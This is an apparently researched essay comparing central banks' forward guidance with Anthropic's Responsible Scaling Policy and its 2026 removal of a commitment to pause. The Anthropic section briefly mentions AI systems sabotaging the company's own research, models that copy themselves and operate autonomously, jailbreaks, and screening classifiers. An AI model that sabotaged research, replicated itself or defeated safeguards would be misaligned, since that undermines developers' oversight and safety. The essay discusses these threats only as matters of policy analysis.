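In February 2014, Carney defended the first phase of guidance by saying it had given businesses confidence that rates would not rise before jobs, incomes and spending were growing sustainably, International Business Times reported. The Bank could point out that it had kept its word, employment had grown strongly and inflation had returned to its target. None of the knockouts had applied. The company surveys support the claim about confidence. However, a recovery was already under way when the Bank announced the rule, and nobody can say how much the guidance added.

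Keeping the rule was also easy. At the December and January meetings, no member of the committee wanted to raise rates, and every member voted to leave them unchanged. The rule apparently never stopped the Bank from doing something it wanted to do, so there is very little evidence about whether the Bank would have kept the rule when it wanted to break it, for instance if most members had wanted a rise while unemployment was still 7.5%.

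Critics objected more to the choice of indicator than to broken promises. Central Banking's *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision* argued that the Bank had reduced a complicated decision to a single number and left out what would happen after the first rise in interest rates. In its February 2014 guidance, the committee addressed the second criticism by describing a gradual path for rates. It also largely conceded the first, having decided that unemployment alone was no longer a good enough measure of slack.

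The Bank had chosen unemployment partly because it did not know how productivity would respond, and it knew that weak productivity would bring unemployment down quickly. In August 2013 it could therefore have named a second indicator to examine at 7%, such as pay growth, and said what reading would lead it to wait before raising interest rates. That would have given people some way to judge its decision in February 2014. But a second number would have made the rule harder to explain, and only about a fifth of households had recognized the rule with a single number.

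## Pandemic guidance in Australia and the United States

Most British households never noticed the Bank of England's threshold. Australian households did notice their central bank's pandemic guidance, but they remembered the date rather than the condition. The Reserve Bank of Australia said it would not raise interest rates until inflation was back within its target range, which it did not expect before 2024. When it raised them in May 2022, many people thought it had broken a promise. The US Federal Reserve kept its rule, but by the time it raised rates, inflation was more than twice its target.

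### A condition, a date and a bond

In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia cut the cash rate, its main interest rate, to 0.25%. It feared that unemployment would rise well beyond 10%, and it had almost no room to cut further. So its board promised not to raise the cash rate until there was progress towards full employment and it was confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%. It also targeted a *yield* of about 0.25% on three-year government bonds, meaning the annual return from holding one until it matures.

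A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so a central bank can hold the yield down by buying bonds. It needs to buy few of them as long as investors agree with it about future interest rates, because a three-year yield is roughly the average cash rate they expect over three years. If they expect 0.1% throughout, they will accept a yield of 0.1% without the bank buying anything. If they come to expect 0.1% for two years and 1.1% in the third, they will want about 0.43%, and to keep the yield at 0.1% the bank will have to buy from everyone who no longer wants to hold the bond. In its *Review of the Yield Target*, the Reserve Bank of Australia explains that it preferred a yield target to a regular programme of bond purchases partly because the target reinforced its guidance on the cash rate. Committing money to a yield that matched its forecast made the forecast look more like a promise.

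| Date | Guidance on the first rise in the cash rate | Yield target |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Not until there is progress towards full employment and the board is confident about inflation | 0.25% on the April 2023 bond |
| November 2020 | Not until actual inflation is sustainably within 2–3%; the board does not expect a rise for at least three years | 0.10% on the April 2024 bond |
| February 2021 | Same inflation condition; the board does not expect to meet it until 2024 at the earliest | Unchanged |
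| July 2021 | Same inflation condition; the bank's "central scenario" does not meet it before 2024 | Unchanged, and not extended to the next bond |
| November 2021 | The rate may stay where it is until 2024, but an earlier rise is possible | Ended |

The board made the condition stricter in late 2020, when it decided to wait for actual inflation rather than act on a forecast. It thought meeting the condition would take much faster wage growth, and in March 2021 the governor, Philip Lowe, said wages would probably have to grow by more than 3% a year. Many commentators concluded that the bank now had a wages target.

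The date added nothing in principle, since anyone could have worked it out from the condition and the bank's published forecasts, but it drew attention away from the condition. When a journalist asked Lowe in February 2021 about his "pledge" on interest rates, he objected that he hadn't pledged anything. But in its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, the Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that repeating "2024" had fixed the year in people's minds while they forgot the conditions. A central bank that wants people to borrow has a reason to let its forecast sound more certain than it is. The board had considered describing the uncertainty more fully, but held back because this might make the message less clear and weaken the stimulus.

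### The end of the yield target

In late February 2021, good news about vaccines and a large US spending package led some investors to expect an interest-rate rise before 2024. The Reserve Bank of Australia defended its yield target by buying A$7 billion of bonds. It also charged traders more to borrow the target bond, which made betting against the bank more expensive.

In July, senior staff at the bank discussed dropping the yield target and recognized that doing so early would avoid a forced exit later. The board kept the target but decided not to extend it to the next bond. For most of September, during lockdowns in New South Wales and Victoria, the yield was about 0.01%, well below the target, so the bank could probably have ended the target with little disruption. But it was still worried about the economy, so it kept the target and extended its separate bond purchases.

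On October 27, new figures showed underlying inflation at 2.1%, just inside the target range. The next morning, traders waited for the bank's usual 11:15 announcement of bond purchases, but the bank announced nothing about the target bond. By the close on Friday, the bond's yield had risen from 0.24% to 0.77%. Lowe later described a difficult choice between defending a target that was losing credibility and waiting a few days for the board to meet. The board ended the target on November 2.

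The Reserve Bank of Australia called this exit disorderly. It had bought about A$36 billion of bonds to support the target, and in 2022 it estimated that they would cost it between A$1 billion and A$2 billion. It also lost some credibility. It had said from the beginning that it would end the target before raising the cash rate, but it had never said that it might end the target before the target bond matured, which was still 29 months away. Most market participants had taken the target as a commitment until then. The board later agreed that it should have discussed in advance what to do if the target began to lose credibility quickly.

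### The first rise and the apology

The board raised the cash rate on May 3, 2022, at least twenty months earlier than it had forecast. It judged that its condition for an increase had been met because inflation was above the target range and likely to stay there, and businesses were reporting faster growth in labour costs.

By November the rate was 2.85%, up from 0.10% in April. If the lender passes on the full rise, a household with a A$500,000 variable-rate mortgage pays about A$13,750 more in interest a year. Variable-rate mortgages are unusually common in Australia. New housing loan commitments had risen by as much as 77% while rates were low, and house prices by 25%. Government grants to first-time buyers and a shift in demand towards houses also contributed to these increases, but cheap borrowing was one of the policy's aims.

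That month Lowe apologized at a Senate hearing to people who had acted on the guidance and now regretted it. According to the Inquirer's *Australia’s top central banker apologizes for past rate guidance*, he said the bank had thought it was doing the right thing but, looking back, would have chosen different language. The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that people "did not hear the caveats" and that this was "a failure on our part". The bank had followed its rule, so he was apologizing for how it had described the rule.

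The bank's reviews led to several changes. In normal times, it now prefers to give only general guidance about the near future, or none. It will talk about inflation and unemployment, but generally not about wages or other things that drive them. If interest rates fall to their floor again, it may make a stronger commitment, preferably tied to economic conditions. If it gives a date, the date will probably be near. The board thinks it is unlikely to use a yield target again.

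The board also agreed to consider a wider range of scenarios, including good ones. It had concentrated on insuring Australia against disaster and never told the public what it would do if the economy recovered quickly. The Reserve Bank of Australia suggests that it could have promised not to raise rates until inflation was between 2% and 3%, without the word "sustainably". With that threshold, the board could still have waited after inflation reached the range.

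In July 2022 the Australian government commissioned a review of the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA). According to the RBA Review (2023), it was the first independent and comprehensive review of the bank since the current approach to monetary policy began in the 1990s.

### The Federal Reserve's two conditions

Many officials thought the Federal Reserve had held back employment for no good reason before the pandemic, and it designed its pandemic guidance to avoid doing so again. In December 2015 it had raised rates because officials expected inflation to pick up with unemployment at 5%, close to the 4.9% they thought the economy could sustain. By mid-2019 unemployment had fallen to 3.7%, and inflation was still below 2%.

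It adopted a new strategy in August 2020. After a period of inflation below 2%, it would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. It would also respond when employment was too low, but no longer when employment merely looked too high. On September 16 the rate-setting committee turned this into guidance. It expected to keep rates near zero until employment had reached what it judged to be the maximum *and* inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to moderately exceed it for some time. The "and" meant that either condition could keep rates at zero:

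| | Employment below its maximum | Employment at its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation below 2% | Rates stay near zero | Rates stay near zero (the situation in 2015) |
| Inflation at 2% and rising | Rates stay near zero (the situation in 2021) | The committee can raise rates |

This rule would have prevented the 2015 rate rise. But while employment seemed low, it kept rates at zero however high inflation went, because it lacked the inflation limit that the Federal Reserve had included in its 2012 guidance.

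Two members of the committee dissented. Robert Kaplan wanted more flexibility once the economy was on track to recover. Neel Kashkari, who was more worried about raising rates too soon, wanted to wait until inflation excluding food and energy had reached 2% "on a sustained basis". Yet Kashkari's version might have let the committee raise rates earlier, because it had no employment condition.

In December 2020 the committee also committed to buying at least $120 billion of bonds a month until it had made "substantial further progress" towards its goals. Its chair, Jerome Powell, promised plenty of warning before it slowed the purchases, and the committee intended to finish them before raising rates.

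Inflation excluding food and energy was 1.6% in February 2021, above 3% a few months later and 4.8% by the committee's December meeting. Through November, the committee attributed it largely to transitory factors. On December 15 it dropped the word "transitory" and acknowledged that inflation had exceeded 2% for some time, but repeated that it expected to keep rates near zero until the labor market reached maximum employment. It raised rates on March 16, 2022. That month, inflation excluding food and energy was 5.4% and unemployment was 3.6%. Overall consumer price inflation peaked at nearly 9% in June.

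### The guidance or the forecasts?

Eggertsson and Kohn argue in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (2023) that the guidance delayed the response. The committee had made employment a precondition for raising rates just when the labour market was unusually hard to assess. Unemployment was 6.1% in March 2021, well above the 4% that officials thought sustainable, and many people had left the workforce. But employers were struggling to hire, with 0.88 vacancies for each unemployed person, compared with an average of 0.63 between 1993 and 2008, when inflation was mostly close to 2%. The ratio passed 1 in May, reached 1.6 by December and was about 2 when rates rose. Kaplan and researchers at the Dallas Fed warned in May 2021 that the labour market was tight, with little apparent effect.

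The plan for bond purchases caused further delay. At the December press conference, Powell said it would not be appropriate to raise rates while the Federal Reserve was still buying bonds, and it needed two more meetings to finish. Eggertsson and Kohn see no good economic reason for finishing the purchases first. They think earlier action would have lowered inflation somewhat and allowed rates to rise more gradually, though they do not claim it would have prevented the surge in inflation, which was global.

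Meade (2023), in *Ellen Meade’s comments on Gauti Eggertsson and Don Kohn’s “The Inflation Surge”*, replies that Eggertsson and Kohn blame the new strategy too much. Meade, who had worked on the review that produced the strategy, points out that the September 2020 statement contained an escape clause, which allowed the committee to adjust its policy "if risks emerge that could impede the attainment of the Committee's goals". But the clause was in a separate paragraph, and Meade agrees that it belonged in the guidance itself, as in 2012. Eggertsson and Kohn note that the committee never used the clause. The clause did not specify what level of inflation would count as such a risk, so the committee never had to decide whether to use it.

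Meade also cites Loretta Mester, then president of the Cleveland Fed, who agreed that the committee should have acted sooner but attributed the delay mainly to optimistic inflation forecasts. Private economists' forecasts support her explanation. In late 2021 these economists, who were not bound by any guidance, also expected inflation to fall from about 5% to about 2.5% during 2022. A committee that believed this would have had little reason to raise rates quickly, whatever it had promised.

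Both explanations are probably right, but for different months. The mistaken forecasts are enough to explain why rates did not rise before the autumn of 2021. By December the committee had recognized that inflation was a more serious problem, but it was still waiting for employment to improve and for its bond purchases to end. On that reading, the guidance itself delayed the rate increase by perhaps three months. The delay may have been longer if the guidance also affected how officials read the evidence. Eggertsson and Kohn suggest that a committee told to worry only about low employment will give more weight to signs of weakness when the evidence is mixed.

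Powell came to regret requiring both conditions. "I don't think I would do that again," he said in November 2022.

### Keeping a promise for too long

Kydland and Prescott's theory of time inconsistency had led economists to expect the opposite problem. In *Average inflation targeting*, Jia and Wu (2023) apply it to the Federal Reserve's new strategy. Suppose a central bank promises that inflation will average 2% over two years, and it comes in at 1% in the first. To keep its promise, the bank must aim for 3% in the second. If people believe it will, they raise prices and wages more in the first year, which keeps inflation from falling as far. But once the second year arrives, the bank already has this benefit and would do better to aim for 2%. In their model, a bank gains credibility by leaving the averaging period vague, because more people go on believing the announcement. The Federal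 Reserve did leave it vague, and never defined "moderately" or "for some time".

On this theory, the danger was that the Federal Reserve would raise rates too early. Instead, it kept rates low after its promise had stopped being useful. Penalties that deter an organization from breaking a good rule make this problem worse, because they give the organization another reason to keep following a rule that no longer suits the circumstances. A numerical escape clause, such as the 2.5% in its 2012 guidance, would have helped the Federal Reserve.

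The Reserve Bank of Australia kept its condition for raising the cash rate. The date it gave for an increase was a forecast, which proved wrong. The yield target comes closest to a broken promise, because the bank abandoned it while investors were relying on it. But defending the target to the end would have meant buying bonds at prices that no longer made sense, and a published exit condition would have let the bank drop the target without breaking a commitment.

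### Canada's moving date

The Bank of Canada used similar guidance, and handled the date better. In July 2020 it said it would hold its policy rate at 0.25% until the economy had used up its slack, so that inflation would sustainably meet the bank's 2% target. In October it added that it did not forecast this happening until 2023. As its forecasts changed, it brought the date forward. In April 2021 it moved the date to the second half of 2022, and in October 2021 to the middle quarters of 2022. In January 2022 it announced that the condition had been met, and in March it raised rates. The Reserve Bank of Australia kept its date at 2024 for most of 2021, partly because bringing it forward would have undermined the yield target.

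*Extraordinary Forward Guidance in Canada During the Pandemic* (Sutherland, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper that does not represent the bank's official view, uses this experience to distinguish two kinds of guidance. *Ordinary* guidance resembles a forecast (Delphic), while *extraordinary* guidance is a conditional promise to keep rates at their floor (Odyssean). A firmer commitment stimulates the economy more but is harder to change. If inflation then rises unexpectedly, the central bank must choose between its reputation for keeping its word and its reputation for controlling inflation.

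Sutherland also distinguishes between a *policy error*, a poor decision given the forecasts available, and a *forecast error*. Inflation in Canada reached 8.1% in June 2022, but the bank's forecasts had consistently shown it returning to target, so on this view the guidance had not stopped the bank from acting on its forecasts. This defence is only partly convincing, because the bank relied heavily on its estimate of the output gap in both its public guidance and its forecasts. An error in that estimate could therefore make the guidance look right when judged against the forecasts. Sutherland acknowledges that vacancies per unemployed person had returned to their 2019 average by July 2021, and that the bank might have ended the guidance earlier if it had paid more attention to such measures.

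The paper recommends that central banks make such commitments *bounded*, by saying from the start that they will drop them if the outlook changes substantially. This would help the public, but the Federal Reserve's commitment already included such a condition, and the committee didn't use it. Sutherland would also tie guidance to forecasts rather than to current data, since interest rates take time to affect inflation. That works only if the forecasts are good. Canada's guidance depended on a forecast and the Federal Reserve's on actual results, but the two central banks first raised rates only two weeks apart.

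### The retreat from guidance

Officials at the European Central Bank have drawn harsher conclusions. Its president, Christine Lagarde, said in 2023 that she regretted having "felt bound by our forward guidance", which had committed the bank to finish buying bonds before it raised rates. In 2024 her colleague Isabel Schnabel argued that guidance is useful only when the economy is fairly stable, because in a volatile economy a central bank must either respond too late or contradict its own guidance.

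In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's new chair, Kevin Warsh, went further. At his first press conference he confirmed that the committee had removed guidance on future interest rates from its statement, which he had also shortened sharply, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Warsh's gamble*. He announced a task force on communications, which would also consider changes to the committee's published forecasts and press conferences. The Irish Times' *New Fed chief seeks to end forward guidance* (2026) summarised his view that guidance makes it harder for the Federal Reserve to change course.

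Warsh also thinks investors have come to depend on guidance. He wants them to study the economy for themselves so that the Federal Reserve can learn from market prices. This concern is reasonable and much like the one Broadbent raised in Britain.

Guidance is still useful because it influences borrowing costs before the central bank changes its own rate and because it reduces sudden market swings. When the Federal Reserve surprised investors in February 1994 with its first rate rise in five years, the Dow Jones index fell 2.4% in a day. George Pearkes, an investment strategist, told Rugaber that without guidance, mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher. He also expected investors to pay more attention to speeches by the committee's other 18 members, so the Federal Reserve may end up giving guidance anyway, with less control over the message.

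Few of these critics would rule out guidance in a crisis. Warsh considers it more effective in financial crises and downturns, and the Reserve Bank of Australia has kept it as an option. They disagree with Sutherland mainly about ordinary times. Sutherland wants central banks to regularly publish forecasts of their own interest rates, with alternative scenarios, so that the public gets used to seeing the forecasts change. The Reserve Bank of Australia has decided against publishing such a forecast.

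The economist David Andolfatto, a former Federal Reserve official, agreed with Warsh about dropping guidance but told Rugaber that the Fed needed to replace it with a contingency plan. The plan would set decision rules for responding to a war, an oil shock or persistent inflation, without predicting which will happen.

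## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a contingency plan for dangerous AI, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out what the company would do if a model became dangerous, including stopping work, but did not forecast when a model would become dangerous. Eleven other companies have since published similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to stop from its policy.

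### The original rule

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into *AI Safety Levels*, or ASLs. A model that passed a stated level of ability, for example in biology that could help someone build a weapon, triggered a requirement for stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

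Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. For those higher levels, it had therefore promised to pause if it lacked safeguards it had not yet decided on.

The escape clause was narrow. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have met that condition.

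### A wider exit

Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. It would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This clause was in a footnote, while the announcement stressed that Anthropic was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

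Other parts of the rule became looser too. Under the 2023 policy, a model able to copy itself and operate autonomously would have triggered stricter safeguards. From 2024, the same ability was only a "checkpoint" that led to more testing. Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance. Instead, it would argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds, because its best tests changed often and fixed ones might miss new dangers. The reason is sensible, but the change gives up most of the protection against choosing a test after seeing the result.

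At the same time, Anthropic (2026) records on its update page, the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls:

| What the 2023 policy required | What Anthropic did | What version 2.0 required |
|---|---|---|
| A round of tests every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | A round every six months |
| Particular placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used other tasks, which it considered stronger | No prespecified tests |
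| Serious attempts to draw out a model's abilities | Left basic prompting techniques out of some tests | Effort to match what an adversary would make |
| A safety buffer for models scaled up sixfold | Did not design one set of tests to establish the buffer | Informal estimates, with no fixed buffer |

Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily, and none looks dangerous. Few of the clinical-trial teams that switched outcomes disclosed as much. But the company mainly concluded that it needed more flexibility, and in most of these cases it relaxed the requirement it had missed.

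A smaller revision in March 2025 dropped Anthropic's commitment on the undefined levels, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic now considered this needlessly complicated, because dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

### May 2025: an edit and a precaution

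On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to protect a model's weights from theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government, from the threats it covered. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Later that month, the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

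Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces the reasons for the edit. The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a *jailbreak* (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. The other threat behind ASL-3, AI systems sabotaging the company's own research, didn't generally depend on theft.

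This reasoning is plausible, and Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the change. The timing is harder to defend. In the change log entry, Anthropic did not state whether it already expected to need the standard that month, which a reader would most want to know. Willroth and Atherton's template for psychologists has a field for this information.

The activation was the policy's best moment. Anthropic had not established that its model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer make a strong case that it hadn't, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included *classifiers*, separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. According to Anthropic (2026), having to meet the standard pushed it to build better classifiers, and the cost was reasonable.

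### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly at the higher thresholds. One of these thresholds covers models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For such models, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to share the most worrying threats with policymakers. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security strong enough to keep state-backed hackers from stealing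 the weights.

Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It kept its existing safeguards but no longer promised to pause if it lacked stronger ones. What remained of that promise went into Appendix A, where the commitments depend on competitors:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic would need | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay work as needed while the lead lasts |
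| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay work until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

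A "highly capable" model is one that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself. Even for such a model, Appendix A requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors are careful. It requires no delay in a close race with one careless competitor. This is the most likely situation, since by Anthropic's account the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

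Williams and Freund say the change moved Anthropic's starting point from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals lagged, to weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The safeguards also became harder to check. Earlier versions listed specific controls, which Anthropic came to consider "overly rigid" for future models. It now recommends a "strong argument", while acknowledging that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good one. The Bank of England made a similar change in 2014, when it replaced the unemployment rate with its own estimate of spare capacity.

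### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear public event that would persuade other developers and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

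Government action had also been slow, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. The highest levels of protection looked unattainable. The think tank RAND defines a security standard called SL5, aimed at stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and describes it as "currently not possible". A company that paused until it could meet such a standard might wait for years while less careful developers set the pace of development. Anthropic argued that the company would then lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and that the world could end up less safe. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

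Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie paper on if-then commitments and later led the work on version 3.0, set out his personal case for it on the day of its release. One of his arguments, as Williams and Freund summarize it, is that costly consequences discourage a company from declaring that it has crossed a threshold. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a company counts the release of a dangerous model without proper safeguards as a loss of 100. It gains by declaring a crossing if

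chance that the model has crossed × 100 > cost of declaring

If the safeguards cost 10, the company should declare a crossing once it thinks the chance of one is above 10%. If declaring means a long pause that costs 80, it will wait until the chance is above 80%. Suppose the tests can only narrow the chance to between 30% and 70%. The same evidence will then lead the company to declare a crossing if declaring costs 10 and to deny one if declaring costs 80.

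Anthropic's record is consistent with this. In May 2025, when the required safeguards were manageable, it activated them as a precaution. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a research threshold, but acknowledged that such judgements were more subjective than it would like. The determination may well have been right, but outsiders could not tell whether it was sound or merely convenient.

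The incentive is real, but removing the consequence is only one way to deal with it. Clinical trials have the same problem, since stopping a trial is expensive for the sponsor, so an independent committee interprets the data. Anthropic left the interpretation to its own staff and reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold. This makes it easier for the company to be honest about its models, but it also has to do less when it declares that a model has crossed one.

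### Was it a promise?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky expected some people to be upset at losing the feeling of "binding ourselves to the mast", the same image economists use for Odyssean guidance. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that the policy had easily come across as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

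Many readers had taken Anthropic's policy as a commitment to pause. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that Anthropic employees had described it that way more than a dozen times, and had contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not speeding up AI development. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and said people had based career decisions on it. On this view, calling the policy a "living document" led readers to expect better safeguards or clearer thresholds, but not the removal of the central commitment.

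Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. His own position was consistent, since his 2024 paper had included an escape clause about competitors and he had long presented if-then commitments as a route to regulation. But his consistency is a weak reply to people who had relied on what other employees told them.

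Some early supporters did not see Anthropic's policy as a guarantee. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* welcomed it because it made a pause more likely if safeguards came too late, but warned that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked people to remember that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader replied asking where he had done so, because it was hard to give him credit without seeing the prediction in context.

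Williams and Freund had mixed views. Their first reaction was rather negative, because dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly signal of danger, and therefore more believable than a written report. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

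They became more positive about the change after comparing Anthropic's options. Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, but it would fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment openly and offer more transparency, which they preferred. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought less was lost than it seemed. They still wanted firmer unilateral commitments, such as minimum spending on safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. They added that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the real problem is collective action.

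### Did any written condition apply?

The 2024 escape clause comes closest to Anthropic's main reason for deleting the commitment. It applied if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic did not invoke it. Version 3.0 describes a careful developer pausing while careless ones press ahead, and adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was preparing for a case that the clause required to exist. The clause also let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a particular rival, which is a narrower permission than deleting the commitment.

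The difficulty of building the strongest safeguards does not count as an exception, because the policy prescribed a pause for a company that could not build its safeguards in time. Unclear test results and slow governments were new considerations that neither version of the escape clause mentioned.

That leaves the general right to revise, which Anthropic used openly and according to its own procedure, so version 3.0 broke no rule. But if a company can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes, outsiders can't learn much from the commitment about what the company will do when it becomes difficult to keep. One of the critics said that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

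Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency applies to only part of this. Anthropic had foreseen competition and written a clause about it. It had also already gained what it could from the original promise, since rivals had copied the policy and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on it. But the ambiguity of the tests does seem to have surprised the company. A clause stating what to do when tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold would have dealt with that honestly, and the company could have based it on its precaution of May 2025.

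### How Anthropic discloses changes

Anthropic records each revision in a change log inside the policy and keeps the old versions online. By May 2026 it had also posted marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not of 3.0, the most important one. The change log's two-sentence entry for 3.0 describes it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation. The explanation is long and candid about the old policy's failures, but it never uses the word "pause". Readers could work out the change to the pause commitment from the policy's introduction, but the plainest statement of it was in Karnofsky's personal post, which called it the biggest change in the new version. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but Anthropic could have published a readable list of deleted commitments, as Zhu recommends.

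Version 3.0 added a duty to report deviations, which most of the earlier rules lacked. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a *Risk Report* on the dangers of its models and the safeguards in place. It must then follow the practices it has described or report noteworthy departures, including temporary ones, and explain how they affect the overall risk. If it decides to go ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must explain the comparison and get the report approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on changes to the policy itself.

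Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the reports. Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must publish their views and can't have a financial interest in the company. In a separate review about once a year, outsiders check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

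Some of these rules have since changed. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic promised to disclose the existence of every redaction, but stopped giving the full report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees now see it, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited the sensitivity of the material and its own growth. Under the earlier arrangement, many more people could object if the public version hid too much.

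The other new document is the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The company promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it, and it moves completed or substantially altered goals to a public archive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves a February 2026 goal to find jailbreaks, by January 1, 2027, at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward programme combined. The entry keeps the original wording, the deadline, the method of assessment and the company's "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic reported meeting the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with outsiders' findings from April to September.

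This is close to good preregistration, with a dated prediction and a test named beforehand, although Anthropic graded the result itself. It also chose the goals because it thought it could reach them. The October version of the Roadmap added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

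### A pause without a rule

In April 2026 Anthropic had added a line to Appendix A clarifying that it could still pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. That autumn it did so, delaying pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

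In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the industry should slow down. He considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice in such a close race. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a year-long pause might have very different effects, but a short pause may hurt a developer less than the argument for version 3.0 implied.

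Anthropic decided that its next model needed a higher standard of security and alignment, and announced the standard and the delay together, so outsiders had no earlier text to check either against. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had welcomed earlier temporary slowdowns in comments to Fortune (2026), but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

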